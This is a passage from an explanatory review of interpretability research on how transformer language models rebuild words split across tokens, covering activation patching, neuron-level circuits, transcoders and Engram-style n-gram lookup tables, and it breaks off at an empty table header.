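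A dictionary of 10 million features with a hundred active at once is consistent with heavily shared neurons, but the training procedure rewards sparse descriptions, and the researchers again chose the number of features. They also replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder and tested it on prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, but a replacement that differs half the time still isn't a complete inventory of what the neurons compute.

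Ameisen and colleagues warn that the replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism. For multi-token words, it could hide the steps by which the model builds the word. Suppose a model first combines "ort" with "n" and adds the remaining pieces of "northeastern" in later layers. A transcoder feature could detect the finished word in one step and write directly to all the later layers. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved from "social" to "security" but not why "security" attended to "social".

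The same study compared transcoders with a version of the model that kept only strongly active neurons and set the rest to zero. Neurons were more interpretable at higher activations, which suggests that much of the difficulty in interpreting a shared neuron comes from its weaker activations. But strong activations can also be ambiguous, since some unrelated triggers made Pythia's "social security" neurons fire more strongly than the phrase did.

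### Small circuits made of neurons

More recent work questions whether learned dictionaries are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components that are enough to produce a behaviour. They studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each candidate circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages and measured

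$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb form, and "nothing" means that they had replaced every component. If the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the circuit and kept the rest. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should then lose the behaviour.

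About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons (about 0.04%) came close to a perfect result on both tests, which is roughly the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed for the same task. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the researchers count a neuron separately at each token position.

Two changes made the circuits this small. The first was to use the neurons themselves, which reduced the size of the circuits by a factor of about 100. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. The second was a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, which closed the remaining gap. Like the random-basis test in Pythia, the 100-fold reduction supports the conclusion that neurons are meaningful units. It is stronger evidence in one respect, because it comes from changing the model's activations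 and observing its output.

Small circuits can still be made of shared neurons, however. Each test measures how many neurons one behaviour needs, without counting the other behaviours those neurons serve. If every behaviour used 200 neurons and none were shared, Llama would have enough neurons for only about 2,300 behaviours. The three "social security" neurons would also look like a very small circuit, even though each responds to many other things. The agreement test used short sentences that followed a few fixed patterns, so most of a neuron's unrelated triggers never appeared.

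In a second example, Arora and colleagues studied a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Changing the activations of a group associated with Texas made the model name capitals of other states. But one first-layer neuron in the "Dallas" group was described as responding primarily to Houston. This overlap is hardly random, since both cities are in Texas, but it means the neuron is not a detector for "Dallas". Because a language model wrote the descriptions, they are useful labels but not a full account of what each neuron responds to.

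Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a model represent more features while keeping circuits small. They didn't test this by comparing with a model without gates, and their additional experiments used Gemma 2, which also has them. If they are right, the degree of sharing in Pythia may be a poor guide to newer models.

Researchers could measure sharing directly by using the same circuit-finding method to trace the early-layer circuits behind the predictions that follow a thousand unrelated compounds, then counting how often the same neurons recur. Two random sets of 200 neurons from across Llama would have about 0.09 neurons in common on average, or about 2.8 if all of them came from the same layer. Much greater overlap would suggest sharing, provided that the recurring neurons respond to the specific pairs and don't fire at the end of any two-word expression.

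## Does the MLP look words up or compose them?

An early MLP layer could rebuild a split word in two ways. It could recognise the exact token sequence and output a stored vector for it, or it could gradually transform the combined signals from the tokens. Busigin and Pinter's experiments on Llama 2 show that attention brings information about the earlier token to the last one, where an early MLP layer then plays an important part in rebuilding the word. They conclude that the MLP composes words instead of looking them up. But their main evidence is that the response was smooth when they scaled the layer's output, and neurons that worked like switches would produce much the same result. Engineers have also built models with an explicit table of token pairs and triples. Most of these models use the table, so lookup can replace some early computation, but this doesn't show that ordinary models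 work by lookup.

### Two accounts of the same step

The lookup account grew out of the idea that MLP layers are key-value memories. *From Tokens to Words* proposes a version in which attention gathers the pieces of a word at its last token, and the MLP layers retrieve the whole word from an internal lexicon. For 85% of the words tested, an MLP layer wrote an update promoting the full word before the word became readable in the residual stream. The paper calls the lexicon "soft" because several vectors may combine to form a word and more than one layer may store it.

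If the MLP composes words, the model needs no stored entry for "advanced". The MLP would apply the same function to any signals it receives from the tokens, and similar inputs would produce similar outputs.

The two accounts differ most clearly on near misses. Suppose the evidence for a word ranges from 0 to 1. A strict lookup with a threshold of 0.8 writes nothing at 0.7 and the full stored vector at 0.9. A graded transformation might write 70% of the vector at 0.7 and 90% at 0.9. The pair detector $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ falls between the two, since it writes nothing below its threshold and steadily more above it.

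### Words split on purpose

To judge whether a model has rebuilt a word, researchers need a correct version to compare it with. Busigin and Pinter used 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and split them artificially, for example turning "table" into "ta" plus "ble". They then ran the model on both versions and measured

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h_{\text{split}},\ h_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

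where $h_{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream at the last token of the split word and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the residual stream at the single token. Both come from the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

Canonicity tracks what the model predicts. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its top prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

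The researchers then built pairs of splits that share one token. In each pair, one split succeeds and the other fails, and their canonicity differs by at least 0.30.

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

If two splits share their last token, the model starts with the same embedding at that position, so any later difference there must come through attention. If they share their first token, attention can draw on almost the same information, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last token.

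### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers can run the model on "po" plus "or" and save the output of one attention layer at "or". They then run it on "err" plus "or" and substitute the saved output at the same layer and position. If the late-layer vector now resembles the one for "poor", the copied activation carried information that the model uses to build that word.

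Busigin and Pinter reported the share of the gap that each patch closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the successful word, here "poor". Copying the attention output of layer 1, the model's second layer, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Unpatched successful splits averaged 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47). Patching anything before layer 1 had no effect.

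For pairs with the same first token, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so the patch changed little. Copying the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53% of the gap.

As a control, the researchers copied activations from unrelated words, which closed 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP. The real patches also changed the model's behaviour. With the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched its prediction after the intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Among successful splits, the match rate was 60.4%.

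The attention result is strong evidence that layer 1 attention carries information about the first token. The MLP result is harder to interpret, because the output copied from "fo" plus "lder" could contain a combination of the two tokens or information about "lder" alone. In the second case, "folder" could still emerge if later layers combined that information with the "fo" that attention had already brought in. Copying the MLP output from a split such as "ho" plus "lder" into the run on "fo" plus "od" would help distinguish the two cases. If "folder" emerged almost as strongly, the MLP output would mostly contain information about the last token.

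The pairs with the same last token give better evidence that MLP layers respond to both positions. In these pairs, the MLP outputs can differ only because of the first token, and copying the output of one MLP layer closed up to 28% of the gap, with the largest effect at layer 2. But this doesn't prove that the neurons detect the combination, because some might respond to the first token alone. Google DeepMind's measure for names like "Michael Jordan", which subtracts the separate effects of the two parts, would be a more direct test.

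### What attention brings to the last token

Most of the attention effect came from three of the layer's 32 heads. Copying the output of head 27 closed 17% of the gap, and copying the outputs of heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% from adding the two separate results. The effect came almost entirely from what the heads read at the first token, and changing where they attended made almost no difference.

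The three heads don't write the finished word, as their outputs had an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is real but very weak. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge that the MLP then builds on.

The same patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words under the same measure. "Social security" falls between these cases, since each word is intact but the pair has its own meaning. The experiment didn't include such compounds, so its results for "poor" may not carry over to compound-word neurons.

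### Does a smooth response rule out lookup?

Busigin and Pinter tested how much the layer 1 MLP matters by setting its output at the last token to zero. Canonicity dropped from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from removing any single MLP layer, although removing the layer 0 MLP had a similar effect. Removing any MLP layer after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. A canonicity of 0.78 is far above the level of the failed splits, so the layer 1 MLP isn't the only place where the model could recover the word. This counts against the simplest lookup account, in which one layer retrieves the whole word in one step.

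They then multiplied the MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha=1$, then declined. Scaling only the output at the first token had almost no effect. They conclude that the smooth curve rules out a discrete key-value lookup.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the scaling happens after the neurons have fired. Even if a neuron works like a perfect switch, multiplying its output by 0.5 once it is on halves what it writes.

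A small example shows how closely this can match the measured curve. Suppose the intact word points in the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and the rest of the model produces $(1, 0.73, 0.33)$. A switch-like neuron is on and writes $(0, -0.73, 0)$, which removes the second component. Scaling that output gives:

| Factor $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the intact word | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

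The example leaves out the later layers, and its numbers are chosen to match at 0 and 1. But a pure lookup by one neuron can produce a smooth rise, a peak at 1 and a decline.

A better experiment would vary the MLP's input. Researchers could blend the attention signals from the successful and failed runs in different proportions, so that each neuron receives gradually more evidence for "poor". They would still have to record individual neurons, because many neurons that each turn on abruptly can together produce a smooth response. Suppose 100 neurons turn on at evidence levels of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and each writes one hundredth of the word's vector. The layer's total output would rise in steps of 1%, which would look like a straight line on most graphs. Shared neurons make this realistic, because a layer that uses many of them for each word would have many thresholds contributing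 to the same output.

Artificial splits are also a poor test for stored entries. During training, the tokenizer normally left "poor" as one token, so a stored entry for "po" plus "or" would rarely have been useful. The model could still have entries for words that the tokenizer always splits, and use a more flexible process for unfamiliar splits. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they can't test naturally split words with this method, because those words have no single-token version to compare with.

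### Longer words

The same researchers extended the experiment to words split into as many as six tokens, using pairs of words that differ only in their first token. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, but each further token added less than one.

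Distance mattered as well as length. When three-token words differed only in the middle token, the model reached the same point at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

To see what the middle tokens contribute, the researchers took a successful run and replaced the vectors at those positions with vectors from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both runs, so any damage must come from losing information about the first token that had passed through them. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and these were about one layer deeper for each successive position in the word. Replacing all the middle positions together reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The reduction in five-token words was 1.6 times the sum of the effects of replacing each position separately, which suggests that the remaining routes partly compensate when one fails.

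This rules out a design in which the last position receives every token separately and matches the whole sequence in one step. Lookup could still happen in stages, as in the earlier example of "northeastern".

### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter found both steps, with attention passing information and MLP layers using it, in all twelve models they tested. But the number of layers needed differed greatly between models and varied with how each model represents position. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT add a learned vector for each absolute position in the text. Llama, Pythia, GPT-J and Gemma use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance grows.

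The table gives the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap, for seven of the models:

| Model | Position method | Total layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
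| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

A likely explanation is that a head with access to relative distance can select "one token back" directly, while a model with learned positions must first compute which positions are adjacent. The researchers propose this but haven't tested it. The closest comparison is GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share training data, a tokenizer and an activation function, but GPT-J is also more than four times as large. Training two models that differ only in their position method would isolate the cause.

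The difference may also help explain why Pythia's early neurons looked so unlike OPT's. Pythia 6.9B reaches the 80% mark at layer 3, while the OPT model of similar size needs ten layers. If neurons in OPT's first few layers receive little usable information about earlier tokens, they would probably respond mainly to single tokens, like the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found.

Kamoda and colleagues found weights in GPT-2's first attention layer that favour pieces of the same word. But in the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so this preference evidently isn't enough to rebuild the word there.

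### Detokenization as a stage of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, place this process in a broader account of what happens at different depths. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The middle layers were especially robust, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. From this and other measurements, which also covered Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four stages:

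1. Detokenization combines nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up more abstract properties of the text.
3. Prediction ensembling turns these properties into candidate next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening removes features that no longer help the prediction.

The damage from deleting the first layer is weak evidence for detokenization. Later layers depend on that layer's output for every token, so deleting it would cause serious errors even in a text with no words split across tokens. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and place the joining of tokens immediately after it.

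They describe the first layer as a function of the current token only. This is accurate for Pythia, but in GPT-2 and Llama the first MLP layer can already receive information about earlier tokens. Still, the patching results for Llama 2 suggest the description is roughly right in practice, since information about the first token had no measurable effect before layer 1.

Attention patterns give more direct support for the first stage. In early layers, heads attended mostly to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues also compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed a word with sequences whose last four didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, a layer 2 head attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first token, but it didn't show this pattern in the other sequences.

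The account describes where the model combines tokens, so it is consistent with either lookup or composition. The length of the stage also varies across the twelve models compared. For two-token words, it ends within the first few layers in RoPE models but can take up almost a third of the network in OPT.

### A model with a real lookup table

Another approach is to give a model a lookup table and see what changes. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced a module called Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that a transformer wastes its early layers rebuilding the same fixed phrases every time they occur. They reproduce an example from earlier work in which researchers read out what a model represented at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers it was a country, by layer 4 a royal title, and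 by layer 6 Diana herself.

At each token, Engram goes through four steps:

1. It merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple" into one code, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two codes and the last three codes as keys.
3. It uses several hash functions to convert each key into row numbers, and retrieves the learned vectors stored in those rows.
4. It joins the vectors together, scales the result according to how well it fits the context, and adds it to the residual stream.

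The scaling factor, or gate, is

$$\alpha_t = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\gamma(h_t)\cdot\gamma(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the current state, $e_t$ is the retrieved memory, $\gamma$ is again the rescaling function and $d$ is the vector's length. The matrix $W_K$ converts the memory into a form that the model can compare with its state. The gate is always between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies a second projection of the memory by it before adding the result. The lookup itself is strict, since two texts that end in the same three tokens always retrieve the same rows. Only the gate takes the wider context into account.

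Cheng and colleagues compared two 26.7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Both used a mixture of experts, which splits each MLP layer into many smaller networks and runs only a few of them per token. In one model, 5.7 billion parameters of tables replaced some of these networks. That model had a slightly lower loss on the Pile, at 1.950 instead of 1.960, and scored 55.9 instead of 50.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

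In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the tables held 20–25% of the parameters idle at any given token, and it rose when they held more. If the MLPs in these models mainly stored entries for short token sequences, one might expect a table to usefully replace far more of their parameters.

### What changes in the early layers

Cheng and colleagues tested a single module at each layer of a 12-layer model. It worked best at the second layer, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and the benefit shrank in deeper layers. They attribute the first layer's worse result to the gate needing some context to determine whether a retrieved vector fits. The second layer is also where Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 starts to combine tokens, although the two studies number it differently.

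Two measurements suggest that the table does work the early layers would otherwise do. First, the researchers converted each layer's residual stream into a next-token prediction and compared it with the model's final prediction. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final one with Engram than without it. Second, they compared the large models' representations at the last tokens of named entities. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without tables. They conclude that Engram effectively makes the model deeper.

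The first result has another possible explanation, which is that a table of token pairs and triples can store which token usually comes next, as a classic n-gram model does. It could improve early predictions this way without rebuilding any words. The second result is better evidence because it comes from comparing the models at the ends of names, where rebuilding should happen. But similarity between whole layers doesn't show which computation the table replaced.

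The gates give a more specific indication, because they opened at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". However, the model has eight gates per token, not all of them showed a readable pattern, and the researchers displayed the ones that best matched such phrases.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its score on tests of factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. So this model relied on the tables for much of its factual knowledge. The size of the drop may be misleading, because the model was never trained without them.

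None of this shows whether an ordinary MLP layer looks words up or composes them. A table can store the result of a computation, so Engram can store the result for "Alexander the Great" in either case. A more informative comparison would count pair detectors in the early layers of two models that differ only in whether they have tables. If the tables replace these detectors, the model with tables should have fewer of them.

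### When two phrases share a row

A table can't have a row for every possible key. After Engram merges variants, about 99,000 codes remain, which allow nearly 10 billion pairs and almost a quadrillion triples. Different keys therefore have to share rows, which is called a hash collision.

Cheng and colleagues handle collisions by using eight hash functions for each key length, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others. Suppose each table has 1.72 million rows, and the text contains the 30.9 million two-word phrases counted earlier in a billion tokens. About 18 phrases would then share each row. But if the hash functions scatter the phrases at random, only about 3 phrases in 10,000 would share two or more of their eight rows with the same other phrase.

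This is also how three shared neurons identify "social security". A single row is as ambiguous as a polysemantic neuron, but the combination of rows is almost unique. However, the hash functions assign rows at random before training, while a model can learn which features should share a neuron. As a second safeguard, the gate can close when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context.

*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) tested whether collisions do much harm. Lin gave the 100,000 most common pairs and the 100,000 most common triples their own rows, without changing the total number of parameters. These pairs accounted for about 55% of all pair lookups. The average loss was 4.4799 with these separate rows and 4.4809 without them, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs.

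Lin's model used only two hash functions per key length, so collisions should have been more harmful than in Engram, which makes the lack of improvement more striking. But the model was small and was trained on only about 82 million tokens. Its loss of 4.48 corresponds to choosing among about 88 equally likely tokens, so it was a poor predictor of text. Collisions might matter more in a model that has learned finer distinctions. Lin suggests that collisions may help by acting as noise that prevents overfitting, but his results don't establish this.

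### Do the tables really store combinations?

A table could help just by adding parameters for individual tokens. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) tested this while transferring a table from a 7-billion-parameter model to a smaller one. A version that looked up only single tokens gave no benefit and made the training loss worse, so the improvement in the normal version must have come from runs of two or more tokens.

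*Lngram* (2026), which builds its keys from the model's internal representations instead of its tokens, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Using pairs and triples gave an average score of 0.483 on four benchmarks, and adding single-token lookups lowered it to 0.470. Scores on two of the benchmarks were close to chance, so this small difference may not mean much.

Other designs combine lookup and composition to different degrees. Cheng and colleagues describe OverEncoding, a 2025 method that averages n-gram vectors with the ordinary token embeddings before the first layer. Another method, SCONE, uses a separate transformer to compute vectors for frequent n-grams. *NGM* (2026) has no learned n-gram table and instead composes each n-gram's vector at runtime from the model's existing token embeddings.

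Developers have since put explicit tables into much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in Engram tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that these tables feed into the second and fifteenth blocks, as in the original 27-billion-parameter model.

But models don't always use a table when they have one. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two models with tables for token pairs and triples. One model's tables held about 1.77 billion parameters. During training, both models learned to keep the tables' gates almost shut. The average gate value ended at 0.0141 or less, and the tables changed the residual stream by less than 0.85% of its size.

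One reason the report gives is that the models already had another way to combine neighbouring tokens. Convolutions in their first two layers mixed each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and the table's output entered only after that. This would fit Engram's results, where a table helped less the deeper it was placed in the network. Retraining the models without the convolutions would test this explanation. If the gates then opened, that would suggest that lookup and composition can do the same job, and that a model uses whichever is available first.

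## What happens with token combinations never seen in training?

Language models handle most unfamiliar token combinations well, but it's unclear what their pair-detecting neurons do in these cases. When researchers split common English words in ways that the tokenizer never does, models usually reconstruct the words, though they fail badly on some splits. Random pairs of complete tokens rarely cause problems, because each token has meaning on its own. The worst failures come from tokens that contain only part of a character and so have no meaning by themselves. This evidence comes from models' answers or from measurements of whole layers. None of the studies cited here recorded known pair detectors on combinations that were absent from training.

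### Three kinds of unseen combination

- **A new pair of ordinary words**, such as "turnip diplomacy". The separate meanings of the words are enough to give the pair a rough meaning.
- **A familiar word with an unfamiliar split**, such as "poor" as "po" plus "or". The model has a representation of the word, but it normally reaches it through a different token.
- **A string that isn't a word**, such as "nonwith". The model has no meaning to retrieve.

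A pair detector may not respond to an unseen combination. Suppose it computes $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, where $x$ and $y$ measure the evidence for the two tokens of its pair. If there is little evidence for one of them, its output is at or near zero. The residual stream still contains the current token and whatever attention copied from the previous one, so later layers can work with the separate tokens. That may be enough for the model to interpret "turnip diplomacy", but it isn't enough for "po" plus "or", because neither piece means "poor".

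A neuron that detects both "prime factors" and "International Coven" could also fire wrongly on a crossed pair such as "prime Coven". Training does little to prevent this when the crossed pair never appears in the training text, because a false alarm raises the loss only when the pair occurs. Unseen pairs could therefore cause more false alarms than rare ones, although none of the studies cited here tested this.

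A third possibility is a partial response. Pythia's tokenizer, for example, splits "Harvard" only when there is no space before it. If a researcher splits the version with the space into " Har" and "vard", the pair is new, but the embedding of " Har" is probably similar to that of "Har". A detector for the usual pair might receive 0.7 instead of 1 for the first token, which would lower its output from 1 to 0.7.

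### Why artificial splits are nearly a clean test

To test a model on an unseen pair of words, researchers have to search the training text to confirm that the pair didn't occur there, and many developers don't release that text. Splitting a word that is normally one token into several largely avoids this problem.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?* that these tokenizers always represent a given word between spaces with the same tokens. If "poor" is a single token, all of its millions of occurrences in the training text use that token, and none use "po" plus "or". Giving a model "po" plus "or" is also a well-controlled test, because both pieces are familiar tokens and the result can be compared with the result for the intact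 word.

There are a few exceptions. The same two pieces might appear together inside a longer word, and some developers deliberately split tokens during training. DeepSeek-V3's developers, for example, randomly split some tokens that contain several punctuation marks. Similar pairs, like "Har" plus "vard", may also have been common.

A model may already have the skill to handle a token pair it never saw in training. In GPT-2's tokenizer, "dictionary" is one token but "dictionaries" becomes "diction" plus "aries", so the two forms share no tokens. As Zheng and colleagues note, Kaushal and Mahowald argued in 2022 that cases like this encourage models to learn how their tokens are spelled. A model that knows the spelling of "po" and "or" could work out "poor" without a stored entry for that split.

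### When a split word fails

Some artificial splits work much better than others. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments on Llama 2, "po" plus "or" succeeded but "err" plus "or" failed. Average canonicity was 0.97 in the best fifth of splits and 0.65 in the worst. The model's predictions after the split word also matched its predictions after the intact word far more often in the best fifth than in the worst. Because the fifths are defined by rank, they don't show what share of all splits fail.

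The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the researchers cut it. These examples are among those with the largest differences:

| Intact word | Successful split | Failed split | Top next token after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shown" | "sh" + "own" (0.96) | "show" + "n" (0.29) | "ights" |
| "median" | "med" + "ian" (0.92) | "media" + "n" (0.26) | "ation" |
| "gender" | "g" + "ender" (0.98) | "ge" + "nder" (0.36) | "8" |
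| "cried" | "c" + "ried" (0.92) | "cr" + "ied" (0.29) | "ie" |

After "show" plus "n", the model predicted "ights", which would complete "nights". After "media" plus "n", it predicted "ation", as in "nation". In both cases it treated "n" as the start of a new word, as expected if no detector joined the pieces. "Show" and "media" are also complete words, so the model may have been less likely to process "n" as a continuation. But it also failed on "ge" plus "nder", where the first piece isn't a complete word, and a few extreme examples can't establish a rule.

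Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the model's early layers already show which splits will fail. They averaged the residual stream vectors at the last token over successful splits and over failed ones, and used the difference as a probe:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}$$

A new split's score is the projection of its vector onto $\hat d$. At layer 2 of Llama 2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. An AUROC of 0.94 means that a successful split of an isolated word scored higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. A probe fitted to isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for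 isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

These scores overstate how well the probe would predict the outcome for an arbitrary split. The researchers defined success and failure as the top and bottom fifths by canonicity and left out the middle 60%, where the cases are hardest to tell apart. The probe may also rely partly on the last token's identity. The researchers kept all splits of a word in the same set, but a final "n" could still appear in both the training and test sets. If splits that end in a single letter usually fail, a probe could learn this without detecting anything about the combination. The AUROC rises over the first layers, so the last token's identity probably doesn't fully explain the scores. Testing the probe only on last tokens absent from its training data would show whether it relies on their identity.

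### Telling words from invented strings

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state differs between real words and meaningless strings. They took 10,000 words from the Gutenberg collection of books that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens each. They then made non-words by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position. For example, "ing" stayed at the end, because a non-word that began with "ing" would be easy to spot from that one token.

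The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer. To classify a new string, they found the four most similar vectors among the labelled examples and checked whether those came from words or non-words. In the first layers, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. Three other models showed the same pattern.

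This could mean that the model represents whether a string is a word, or only whether its sequence of tokens is familiar. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by repeating the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, such as the "h" when "unhappiness" is split into "un", "h" and "appiness". They reasoned that this token occurs with its neighbours just as regularly as the last one, so a test that only detected familiar sequences should work there too. Accuracy at that token was only 61%.

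That control isn't decisive, because a shuffled string may not become clearly unfamiliar until its last token. The real words had probably all occurred in training, while most of the non-words probably hadn't, so the control still didn't separate familiarity from being a word. A better comparison would use meaningless strings that are common in training text, such as user names or product codes. If the model grouped them with words, the test would be measuring familiarity.

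The classifier's errors fit either explanation. It labelled "Unitarianism" as a non-word and the invented strings "quadruropic" and "nonwith" as words. The researchers attribute the first kind of error to the word's rarity and the second to the strings' close resemblance to real words. So the model's internal state for an unseen combination can resemble its state for a real word, at least as this classifier measures it.

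### Reading the whole word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues also took single-token words from Wikipedia text, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces. They gave the model the 100 tokens before each word as context. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and counted a success if the closest match was the original word.

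In Llama 2, the success rate began to rise after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, at least one layer gave the right answer. Without the preceding context, the rates were only slightly lower.

This test is more lenient than canonicity. It counts a word as recovered if, at any of the 32 layers, the word is a closer match than every other token. For canonicity, Busigin and Pinter measure how close the match is at a single late layer. A split could therefore pass the first test in a middle layer and still have low canonicity near the end.

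Words with typing errors were harder for the model. The researchers swapped, deleted or inserted letters, which also changed the tokens. For instance, "develoment" became "de", "vel" and "oment". The success rate peaked at about 40%, and 66% of the misspelled words were readable in at least one layer. Some of these misspellings must have occurred in training, so they test unseen combinations less cleanly than correctly spelled words with artificial splits.

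Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, which inserts an internal vector into a new prompt. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the vector from its last token. If the model then produced all the word's tokens in order, the vector must have contained enough information to identify the word.

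The success rate peaked at 64% with vectors from layers 5 to 7, though some words took up to 15 layers to become readable. The researchers suggest that the model's inner lexicon may lack the 23% of words that never became readable. But to repeat a word, the model has to interpret an unusual input and then spell out the answer, and it could fail at either step even if the vector represents the word correctly. The same method had higher success rates with other models.

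### Do later layers use the rebuilt word?

To test whether later layers rely on the rebuilt word, the researchers split the names of countries into two tokens and asked Llama 2 for their capitals. It answered correctly for 95% of the intact names and 88% of the split ones. They then zeroed the MLP outputs that pointed to the full country name. This affected only about 5% of the layers for each name, but accuracy dropped to 41%. Zeroing the same number of MLP outputs at random lowered it to 74%. The model therefore used the rebuilt names to find the answers, although the test removed the output of whole layers, so it doesn't identify any neurons.

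Kaplan and colleagues also tried adding rebuilt words to the vocabulary. For each multi-token word, they took the vector from the first layer where the word could be decoded with Patchscopes and converted it into an input embedding and an output vector, using a mapping learned from the existing vocabulary. They then trained two small correction matrices on 20 million tokens of text while keeping the rest of the model fixed. As a baseline, they gave each new word the average of its tokens' embeddings.

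The table shows how often the model's top prediction was right. The last two columns cover only the places where a newly added word comes next.

| Text | All words, original model | All words, rebuilt vectors | New words, rebuilt vectors | New words, averaged embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
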